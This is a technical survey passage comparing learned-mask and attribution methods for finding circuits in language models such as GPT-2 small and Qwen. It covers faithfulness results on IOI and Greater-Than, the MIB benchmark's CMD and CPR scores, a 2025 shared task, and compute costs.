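The comparison under optimal ablation is less even because UGS chose its edges for optimal ablation, unlike ACDC and EAP. Those two methods can't learn the constants as they search, so Li and Janson took circuits they had found under counterfactual ablation and tested them under optimal ablation. Li and Janson retrained the constants from the same starting point for every method's circuits, so that UGS wouldn't benefit from constants it had already learned.

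EAP's curve may also understate what attribution can do. Li and Janson say EAP ranks edges by a gradient estimate of their effect on the loss, which here is the KL divergence. Plain EAP can't use KL divergence, which is why *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used task scores for EAP. Li and Janson's code must therefore have done something different.

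Li and Janson also found that, under mean, counterfactual and random-input ablation, optimised circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found circuits had 84–85% lower divergence on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-found ones had only 29% lower divergence on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson conclude that the other ablations exaggerate the damage by feeding misleading values into the model. If so, part of a mask's advantage may come from keeping edges whose replacement values would do harm, whether or not the task needs what those edges carry.

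### Masks over heads and neurons

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on nodes instead of edges, at several levels from whole attention or MLP blocks down to single neurons. Their loss combines the KL divergence with a size penalty and a penalty that applies when the right answer's logit doesn't lead by a set margin. They trained on 150 to 200 examples per task and tested on 378 for gendered pronouns and 1,000 for the other two tasks.

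The table gives their results on GPT-2 small. For node pruning, the edge count includes every possible edge between the remaining nodes. The task score is the logit difference for IOI and pronouns. For Greater-Than, it is a probability difference that counts only years more than ten away from the start year.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | KL divergence | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 3.3% | 2.447 | −0.181 |
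| IOI | Edge Pruning | 5.2% | 0.169 | 3.618 |
| IOI | Node pruning | 6.3% | 0.466 | 5.012 |
| Pronouns | EAP | 6.3% | 0.148 | 2.564 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 1.1% | 0.070 | 3.983 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 5.3% | 0.337 | 4.735 |
| Greater-Than | EAP | 4.1% | 0.086 | 0.374 |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 1.3% | 0.044 | 0.395 |
| Greater-Than | Node pruning | 0.8% | 0.048 | 0.371 |

Edge Pruning has the lowest divergence on every task, and on IOI and pronouns it also keeps fewer edges than node pruning. Node pruning does best on Greater-Than, where it nearly matches Edge Pruning's divergence with fewer edges. Haider and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better, but node pruning's 5.012 on IOI shouldn't count in its favour, because Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for the full model and the margin penalty encourages overshooting.

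Node pruning's advantage is in other measures of size. On IOI, its circuit uses 34 of the 144 heads, compared with 82 for Edge Pruning, and leaves out 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' hidden layers. Edge Pruning has no neuron masks, so it can't remove individual neurons.

Haider and colleagues also tried pruning edges after pruning nodes. On IOI, this kept 2.9% of the edges and gave a divergence of 0.626. On pronouns, it kept 1.2% and gave 0.371, while Edge Pruning's divergence was 0.070 with about as many edges. On IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues' 12 runs kept slightly fewer edges and had less than half the divergence, although the test examples weren't identical. Removing nodes first therefore seems to reduce faithfulness somewhat. Haider and colleagues also pruned Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, again without baselines.

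### Training on the test measure

Most of these results measure faithfulness by KL divergence, which learned masks are trained directly to minimize. The masks could score better because they have fitted the training examples, or because they have fitted this particular metric.

Edge Pruning trains more than 32,000 mask values on as few as 50 examples, so overfitting is a reasonable concern. Results on held-out test sets largely address it. Increasing the IOI training set from 200 sentences to 100,000 reduced the test divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20, and the reduction should have been much larger if the mask had overfitted the 200 sentences. However, the test sentences share their templates with the training sentences, so these tests can't detect a circuit that works only for those templates.

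It is harder to rule out that Edge Pruning did better because it was trained to minimize the same divergence used to score the circuits. This objection is weaker for the comparison with ACDC, which normally uses that divergence to decide which edges to delete, than for the comparison with plain EAP, which has to rank edges by a task score. Edge Pruning also did better on accuracy and on how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, but any circuit that closely matches the model's probabilities will tend to do well on these measures too.

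As a more independent check, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit separately, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the effects. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the relationship between the two effects was nearly linear. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the model's backup components. The check covers only edges that the mask kept, so it can't detect important edges that it left out. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can still misrepresent the model's computation.

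Li and Janson addressed a related worry, that the learned constants in optimal ablation might teach the model the task instead of just switching components off. They compared UGS's circuits with random circuits of similar size, 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. These are the KL divergences:

| Ablation | IOI, UGS | IOI, random | Greater-Than, UGS | Greater-Than, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
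| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Random input | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |

Random circuits stay far from the model even with trained constants, so the constants alone don't produce the behaviour. But nobody optimised the edges of the random circuits, so the test is weaker evidence of what a mask could achieve by searching a huge number of subsets. Training masks on a network with shuffled weights would be a closer control. When Conmy and colleagues did this with node SP, training still lowered the divergence somewhat.

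Optimising a mask for low divergence is appropriate if the aim is to find the smallest circuit that achieves it. But low divergence is weaker evidence that a circuit captures the mechanism when it comes from a mask, because the mask was optimised for it. On the InterpBench models, edge SP's circuits behaved much like the full model but missed more of the intended edges than ACDC's did.

### Stronger baselines and independent tests

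Bhaskar and colleagues, Li and Janson, and Haider and colleagues all used plain EAP rather than EAP-IG, and later work has often done the same. *IBCircuit* (2026), which trains its circuits with a KL loss and a mutual-information loss, uses ACDC and EAP as its edge-level baselines. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges and then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI, the hybrid method's circuits were much more faithful than EAP's and about as faithful as Edge Pruning's, and it took less time than Edge Pruning. The edges EAP scores lowest therefore seem safe to discard, and EAP's errors matter more when it has to choose a small circuit from the remaining edges.

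Integrated gradients can make the circuits found by attribution patching much more faithful. In Tan and colleagues' tests on small transformers, EAP-IG's circuits were almost as faithful as edge SP's, while plain EAP's were much less so. Showing that a learned mask beats plain EAP therefore doesn't show that it beats attribution methods in general.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared Edge Pruning with EAP-IG, neither of which they had developed. They ran both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with KL divergence as the objective. For each method, they took the smallest circuit they had tried that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on validation data under counterfactual ablation. They also included one ACDC circuit for reference, which they did not select in this way. The table gives faithfulness on the test data, where 1 means that the circuit matches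 the full model's average logit difference.

| Method | Edges | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning (three seeds) | 256–268 | 1.002 | 1.486 | 0.971 |
| ACDC | 402 | 0.887 | 1.167 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.985 |

EAP-IG needed 6,498 edges, about 24 times as many as Edge Pruning. The true ratio could be smaller, because 6,498 is 20% of the model's edges, and such a round percentage suggests that only a coarse set of sizes was tested. If the next size down was 10%, EAP-IG might have passed with little more than 3,249 edges, which would still be about 12 times as many as Edge Pruning needed. The missing integrated gradients therefore can't explain Edge Pruning's advantage on this task.

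The difference in circuit size between Edge Pruning and ACDC is much smaller, at roughly 260 edges against 402. ACDC's circuit was less faithful under counterfactual ablation, so it might need more edges to match Edge Pruning's faithfulness, but Zhang and colleagues didn't search for ACDC's smallest acceptable circuit either.

Edge Pruning's circuit has a near-perfect faithfulness score of 1.002, but under mean ablation it exceeds the model's logit difference by almost half. This gives some support to the concern that Edge Pruning fits its circuits to the measure used. The score of EAP-IG's circuit changes less, but that circuit has 24 times as many edges, which leaves fewer to ablate. Zhang and colleagues also found that Edge Pruning's circuits reproduce few of the model's errors.

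For small circuits, ACDC may be a stronger baseline than EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the two at equal circuit sizes in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, and EAP-IG's recovered 2–15%. On Docstring, Zhang and colleagues also measured higher faithfulness for ACDC, at 0.866 with 52 edges compared with 0.842 for EAP-IG with 500 edges.

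ACDC's results vary a great deal between papers. On 30-template IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues' ACDC circuits had a divergence of 0.92 with about 1,100 edges. On a different version of IOI that also mixes templates, Li and Janson's ACDC circuits had a divergence of roughly 0.22 with about 800 edges, which is about as good as Edge Pruning's result in Bhaskar and colleagues' table. The data, altered inputs and settings all differ, so the figures don't show that either team ran ACDC badly. But the two ACDC results differ by as much as ACDC and Edge Pruning do in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison.

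Tuning could account for some of the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues chose a separate node-sparsity target for each task after a few pilot runs, and expected that a fuller search would improve Edge Pruning further. Li and Janson tested their masks against Edge Pruning on its own evaluation settings, where Edge Pruning did not beat HCGS. Masks beat ACDC in both papers despite the different set-ups, so we can be more confident that masks do better than about how much better they do.

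## Scores on the shared MIB benchmark

Faithfulness results from different papers are hard to combine because each team chose its own sentences, altered inputs and settings. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to standardize these choices. Its circuit track covers eleven pairs of a task and a language model. UGS is the only mask-based baseline, and they ran it on three of the pairs. They didn't include ACDC, so MIB compares masks only with attribution.

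### Tasks, models and altered inputs

The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The AUROCs in the section on small transformers come from a fifth model, trained in the InterpBench style. Mueller and colleagues tested each model only on tasks it can do. For example, GPT-2 small picks the right option in only 30% of the four-way multiple-choice questions, so it has scores only for IOI.

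| Task | Example | Models | Training examples | Public test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | a sentence that puts Nick and John at a car dealership and ends "Nick offered a nail to" | all four | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama | 51,800 | 2,000 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four colours to choose from | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
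| ARC, easy | a school science question with four options | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | the same format, with harder questions | Llama | 1,119 | 586 |

Each task also has a private test set of the same size, which only the benchmark's organisers can see. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, names, places and objects into four separate groups, one for each data set. A circuit that works only for the training templates should therefore score badly on the test sets. Bhaskar and colleagues couldn't check for this with their own test sets.

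The altered inputs change the right answer. In the IOI example, replacing the second "Nick" with "John" changes the answer from "John" to "Nick". With every edge ablated, the model produces the output it would give for the altered sentence, so the wrong name gets the higher logit. Suppose the right name's logit is 3.6 higher than the wrong name's when the full model runs on either sentence. On the original sentence, an empty circuit then has a logit difference of −3.6 and a faithfulness of 0, and the full model has a logit difference of 3.6 and a faithfulness of 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 has a logit difference of 0, so it gives both names the same logit and can't do the task.

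### CMD and CPR

Most earlier papers judged individual circuits. MIB judges a method by the faithfulness of the circuits it produces at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. Plotting faithfulness f against size k gives a curve, and the two scores are areas on that plot:

CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and the line f = 1

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, counts any deviation from the model's performance, above or below, as an error. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work used "faithfulness" for both aims and often mixed them up.

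Mueller and colleagues build circuits differently to suit each metric. For CPR, they add the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For CMD, they add the edges with the largest absolute scores, which keeps edges that work for or against it.

They compute the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines. Each size therefore counts in proportion to the width of the gaps on either side of it:

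| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 small | Share of the total area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 325 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 650 | 2% |
| 5% | 1,625 | 4% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 6,498 | 20% |
| 50% | 16,246 | 40% |
| 100% | 32,491 | 25% |

These shares explain the scores of a random ranking. Its circuits recover almost nothing until they include every edge, where f is 1 by definition. That point alone gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The random rankings in MIB score between 0.25 and 0.32 on CPR and between 0.68 and 0.75 on CMD.

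The four smallest sizes together account for 1.4% of the area, so CMD depends very little on the faithfulness of small circuits. For example, method A might have a faithfulness of 0.95 at every size below 100%, while method B has a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 1% of the edges, 0.5 at 2%, and 1 from 5% onwards.

- CMD of A: 0.499 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.037
- CMD of B: 0.009 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.024

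B scores better, but A almost reproduces GPT-2 small's behaviour with 32 of the model's edges. B's 325-edge circuit gives the wrong name as large an advantage as the full model gives the right one, and its 650-edge circuit gives neither name a clear advantage. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand.

In other tests, masks have done best on sparse circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues found that Edge Pruning reached a faithfulness of 0.85 with about 0.8% of the edges, while EAP-IG needed 20% at the sizes they tested. A gap like that would barely change a method's CMD on MIB. A method with a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size up to 10%, and 1 above that, has a CMD of 0.030. A method that recovers nothing up to 0.5% and matches the model exactly from 1% has a CMD of 0.007. The second method matches the model exactly with a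 twentieth of the edges, but its CMD is only 0.023 lower. EAP-IG's actual CMD on this task is 0.03, so its good score on MIB is consistent with its poor result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

### UGS against attribution

The table gives public-test scores from the ICML version of the paper for the three pairs on which Mueller and colleagues ran UGS. All methods use counterfactual ablation. "Exact" means measuring the effect of ablating each edge by itself.

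| Method | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MCQA | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
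| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS ties with all three attribution methods on CMD, and on Qwen it is within 0.02 of the best score. UGS was not trained on the templates used in these tests, so its mask seems to generalize beyond its training sentences. On multiple choice, UGS does clearly worse than every attribution method in the table.

Mueller and colleagues say on the project's website that UGS performs well, and in the paper they call it competitive with EAP-IG-inputs on CMD. These descriptions fit the two IOI results but overstate UGS's performance on multiple choice, where its CMD is two and a half times that of EAP-IG-inputs. Averaged over the three pairs, UGS has a CMD of 0.087, about the same as plain EAP's 0.083 and twice the 0.043 of EAP-IG-inputs.

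UGS's CPR scores are low on IOI for a different reason. A method whose circuits match the model at every size has a CPR of 1, and UGS trains its mask to match the model. Attribution methods can score much higher because they give edges signed scores. Ranking by these scores puts edges from the Negative Name Movers last, so most of the circuits leave them out and favour the correct name more strongly than the full model does. A CPR of 2.30 means an average faithfulness of about 2.7 across the sizes below 100%. With the logit differences assumed earlier, that is a preference of about 16 logits, compared with 3.6 for the full model. Mueller and colleagues say that UGS's lower CPR is unsurprising given what it optimises.

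Ranking by signed score can also fail badly. On IOI in Qwen, plain EAP has a CPR of 0.26, no better than random, although the same scores ranked by absolute value give a respectable CMD of 0.15. UGS scores are unsigned, so they can't have sign errors, and UGS has a CPR of 0.98 on the same task and model.

### Overshooting on multiple choice

UGS's scores on multiple choice look contradictory, since it has the worst CMD of the methods that use gradients and the best CPR in the table. They have a common cause. UGS's scores are probabilities, so ranking them by signed or by absolute value gives the same order, and both CMD and CPR describe the same circuits. That makes it possible to work out how much of the CMD comes from circuits that overshoot and how much from circuits that fall short. (Mueller and colleagues don't make this calculation.)

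area above 1 = (CPR + CMD − 1) / 2

area below 1 = (CMD − CPR + 1) / 2

| Pair | Area above 1 | Area below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 0.185 | 0.015 |

On IOI, UGS's circuits score slightly below the full model and almost never above it. On multiple choice, UGS's circuits do the task, but nearly all of their error is overshoot, meaning that they give the right option a larger margin than Qwen does. If that error were spread evenly over the circuit sizes below 100%, it would amount to a faithfulness of about 1.25.

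The training loss may explain why. UGS minimises KL divergence, which hardly changes when an already confident model becomes more confident. Suppose only two options matter and the right one's logit is 5 higher than the other's, which gives it a probability of 0.993. On the altered input, the difference is −5.

| Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Probability of the right option | KL divergence |
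|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.924 | 0.055 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.999 | 0.011 |

The first and last rows are equally bad by CMD, but the KL divergence is five times as high for the first. Mueller and colleagues set UGS's penalty λ to 0.001, so overshooting this much could lower a mask's total loss if it let the mask remove a dozen more edges. Qwen answers all the multiple-choice questions correctly, which makes high confidence plausible, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

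The other likely cause is that MIB takes circuits of ten sizes from one mask, which UGS trains for a single trade-off between size and divergence. In Li and Janson's experiments on IOI, such masks gave circuits with around 1% of the edges. The larger circuits therefore include edges that the mask had dropped, and training did little to rank those edges correctly. If UGS's circuits on MIB are of similar size, about 98% of the area depends on circuits larger than UGS trained for.

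MIB accepts either a ranking or nine separate circuits, one for each size below 100%, so one could train a separate mask for each size. For UGS, Mueller and colleagues instead tried six values of λ on the validation set, kept the best one and left the other settings at their defaults. The procedure suits EAP-IG better than UGS because an EAP-IG ranking isn't tied to a particular circuit size.

The small training set is a more likely explanation than noise from the small test set. It has only 110 examples for a model with far more edges than GPT-2 small, although Edge Pruning worked with 50 on simpler tasks. The test set has only 50 questions, and plain EAP's CMD on Qwen rises from 0.07 on the public questions to 0.12 on the private ones, but UGS's score barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.19. (The table of private results prints the 0.19 under Gemma, on which UGS never ran.)

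### Joint optimisation and exact effects

Ablating each edge by itself gives the exact quantity that EAP and EAP-IG estimate. This method has the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small but does far worse than UGS on Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.03 on IOI and 0.36 against 0.20 on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it takes so long, which may account for part of the difference. The rest could come from edges that back each other up, whose importance shows only when several are ablated together.

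EAP-IG beats exact ablation on the same two pairs by even more without training anything, so this result is weaker support for training all the edges together than it looks. Blending the two inputs fades all the edges together, which seems to capture much of the benefit of joint optimisation on these tasks. Mueller and colleagues also note that UGS isn't the best method, even though it accounts for many edges at once.

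### The missing pairs

UGS has no scores on Gemma or Llama because its memory use was too high. This leaves out the pairs on which a better method would have the most to gain. On five of the eight missing pairs, the best attribution method already has a CMD of 0.06 or less, and on arithmetic in Llama the two forms of EAP-IG have 0.00. The other three all involve Llama answering multiple-choice or science questions:

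| Llama task | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients don't improve on plain EAP for any of these tasks, and EAP-IG-activations scores much worse on the science questions. Since attribution methods do poorly here, a mask might do better, but these tasks resemble the one on which UGS did worst.

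### Edge Pruning with a warm start

The BlackboxNLP workshop of November 2025 ran a competition on MIB, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team used a learned mask. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores instead of a uniform mask, hoping this would speed up convergence and refine the scores.

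1. Score every edge with EAP-IG-inputs and take the absolute values.
2. Rank the edges within each layer, and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1.
3. Turn the ranks into starting mask parameters, chosen so that the mask keeps 5% or 10% of the edges on average.
4. Train the mask with Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps, a third as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used on GPT-2 small.
5. Give each trained mask value a plus or minus sign.

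The last step is new, since mask values don't normally have signs. Mondorf and colleagues tried two ways of recovering them. The first reuses the sign of the edge's original EAP-IG score. The second runs the model with the trained mask in place and takes the sign of the gradient with respect to each mask value. They used a search on the validation data to choose between the two methods and to set the learning rates and sparsity targets. Based on that search, they used the gradient signs for GPT-2 small and the EAP-IG signs for both Qwen tasks.

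They entered three versions. One is the warm-started mask alone. Another averages the scores of EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, with no mask. The third averages all four. These are the private-test results, with the earlier methods for comparison:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MCQA | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
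| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 1.61 | 0.76 |
| UGS | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Warm-started Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of three attribution methods | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Mondorf and colleagues report lower CMD scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues give those figures for EAP-IG-activations, so Mondorf and colleagues probably mislabeled the row. With the scores above, the average of all four methods beats EAP-IG-inputs on CMD and roughly ties with EAP-IG-activations.

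The warm-started mask shows that masks can reach a high CPR. Edge Pruning trains on KL divergence, as UGS does, but scores 2.37 on GPT-2 small compared with 0.97 for UGS. Signed mask values let the ranking leave out edges that hurt the right answer. The validation search also favoured a high CPR because it minimised CMD minus CPR. CPR varies far more than CMD between good methods, so it largely determined which settings were chosen.

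### What the mask adds

Mondorf and colleagues report that the warm-started mask improves CPR by an average of 0.16 over EAP-IG-inputs. Almost all of that comes from GPT-2 small, where the gain is 0.48, while the changes on the two Qwen tasks are −0.02 and +0.01. The pattern is the same on the public test, where CPR rises by 0.37 on GPT-2 small but falls by 0.01 on IOI in Qwen and by 0.17 on multiple choice.

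GPT-2 small is also the only pair for which the search took new signs from the gradient. On both Qwen tasks, the mask kept EAP-IG's signs and its CPR didn't improve. The gain might therefore come from better signs rather than better mask values. The new signs depend on the trained mask, since the gradient is measured with most edges ablated. But a gradient takes only one backward pass, so it would matter a good deal if the signs accounted for most of the gain. An entry that combined the trained mask with EAP-IG's signs on GPT-2 small would show how much the new signs contribute.

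A second comparison sets the average of all four methods against the average of the three attribution methods. The two differ only in the mask:

| Pair | Change in CMD, private | Change in CMD, public | Change in CPR, private | Change in CPR, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, MCQA | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.23 |

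Adding the mask raises CPR on two of the three pairs, and on multiple choice it also lowers CMD. This is the best evidence on MIB that a mask helps. The improvement on multiple choice appears on both test sets, and the resulting CMD of 0.04 is the lowest of any method in the table.

But it isn't clear how much of this gain comes from training the mask. On multiple choice, the attribution average does badly on CPR because two of its three members do. EAP scores about 0.85 and EAP-IG-activations about 0.77, while EAP-IG-inputs scores over 1.1. The mask starts from EAP-IG-inputs and uses its signs, so adding the mask to the average partly counts EAP-IG-inputs twice. Giving EAP-IG-inputs double weight, with no mask, might produce some of the same gain. Mondorf and colleagues tried weighted averages and found that the plain mean worked best, but they don't report scores for this combination.

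Another complication is that mask values run from 0 to 1, while attribution scores depend on the size of the model's logits and activations. Mondorf and colleagues describe no step that brings the two to a common range. The mask dominates the average if most attribution scores are far below 1, but it hardly changes the order at the top if the largest are well above 1. The second case could explain why the mask has no visible effect on IOI in Qwen, on either score or either test set.

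The competition's scores, like the rest of MIB's, are a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. Mondorf and colleagues set sparsity targets of 97.5% for IOI, which leaves about 810 edges in GPT-2 small, but most of the area in the score comes from circuits at least eight times that size. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether the warm start finds better small circuits than EAP-IG, even though finding small circuits is the main purpose of Edge Pruning.

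### Better edge selection without a mask

Nikankin and colleagues entered the same competition using EAP-IG's scores and changed only how they turned the scores into a circuit. Their entry shows roughly how much one can gain without training anything.

They made three changes. First, they recomputed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and dropped edges whose scores weren't reliably positive or negative. About 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% of those in Qwen on multiple choice, changed sign between samples. Second, they reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value, because ranking by absolute value alone tended to include too many negative edges. Third, they used integer linear programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score, instead of a greedy search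 that works backwards from the output.

The gains were small. The table compares their greedy baseline with the combination that they chose for each score, on the public test sets:

| Pair | CMD, greedy | CMD, improved | CPR, greedy | CPR, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
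| Qwen, MCQA | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma, ARC easy | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each score improves on four pairs and worsens on two, and only the CPR gain on IOI in Qwen is large. On the validation data, dropping unstable edges raised the CMD for that pair from 0.025 to 0.285, so Nikankin and colleagues left this step out of the method they chose for CMD.

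In early experiments, exact optimisation by integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but those circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance very well. If they're right, the next step is to improve the scores, for example by training a mask.

On the private test, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives their entry these scores next to the warm-started mask:

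| Entry | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MCQA | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better selection, no mask | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Warm-started Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |

The mask has the higher CPR on two pairs and ties on the third. The CMD scores are within 0.01 of each other on every pair. It is odd that the mask doesn't do clearly better on CMD, since it is trained to match the model's behaviour, but IOI leaves very little room for improvement on CMD, and the mask's settings came from a search that favoured CPR.

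Better selection was also practical on more models. Nikankin and colleagues have scores on nine model-task pairs, including three with Llama, while Mondorf and colleagues entered only the three required pairs. But Nikankin and colleagues' method isn't uniformly reliable. On multiple choice in Llama, its CMD is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* names no overall winner. The selection method did especially well on CMD, and the four-way average did especially well on CPR. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, their method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, so results from GPT-2 small alone may not hold for other models.

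### How stable the baselines are

Papers sometimes report different MIB scores for the same method. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice in Qwen, while Nikankin and colleagues' EAP-IG baseline gets 0.18 on the same public test, nearly as bad as UGS's 0.20. On IOI in Gemma, the two CPR scores are 3.20 and 5.62. Mondorf and colleagues also say they couldn't reproduce the baselines exactly.

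The difference may come partly from how each team built its circuits. Nikankin and colleagues describe the greedy search as MIB's standard procedure, but Mueller and colleagues say they simply took the top-scoring edges for every method except one that doesn't use ablation. The two runs of nominally the same method differ by 0.10, which is more than most of the gaps between methods in these tables. UGS's weak result on multiple choice would look quite different compared with the second baseline.

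The tables in *Findings* also make comparison harder by putting the entrants' private-test scores beside baseline scores that match the public test. Most methods score about the same on both sets, but Nikankin and colleagues' CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small is 2.51 on the public set and 1.89 on the private one. EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.85 on the public set and 1.89 on the private one, so the private sentences aren't harder. The leaderboard entry may have used a different combination of Nikankin and colleagues' methods, or the scoring code may differ. On the private set, their CPR is no better than that of EAP-IG-inputs on any of the three pairs that both teams entered.

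The public leaderboard has stayed open since the competition, so these scores may no longer be the best. Each method's overall average covers only the model-task pairs it has scores for, so a method run only on the smaller models can look better than one also run on the larger ones. For example, EAP-IG-inputs has an average CMD of 0.043 on the three pairs that UGS was run on, but 0.068 on all eleven. Readers can compare two methods fairly by filtering the table to the pairs both share.

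## Time and memory

UGS needed too much memory to run on MIB's two larger models. The usual obstacle to running ACDC is time. EAP needs little time or memory if it processes its examples in small batches, so choosing a learned mask means using more of both to get more faithful small circuits.

### Counting passes

A rough count for GPT-2 small shows the order of magnitude of each method's compute. The unit is one forward pass on one sentence, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, counts as two units. The count assumes that each method uses 200 sentences, each paired with an altered version.

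| Method | Calculation | Units for one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 200 × (2 forward + 1 backward) | 800 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, five steps | 200 × (2 forward + 5 forward and backward) | 3,400 |
| EAP-IG-activations, five steps in 12 layers | 200 × (2 forward + 60 forward and backward) | 36,400 |
| Edge Pruning | 3,000 steps × 32 sentences × (3 forward + 1 backward) | 480,000 |
| ACDC | 200 × 32,491 edges | 6,500,000 |

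Edge Pruning runs one forward pass on the altered sentence, one through the full model to get the target probabilities, and one with the masks in place.

Mueller and colleagues note that exact ablation and ACDC both take a number of passes proportional to the number of edges in the model. Attribution methods avoid this because they score all the edges together. The user decides how long to train a mask, so the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of edges, although each step gets slower as the model grows.

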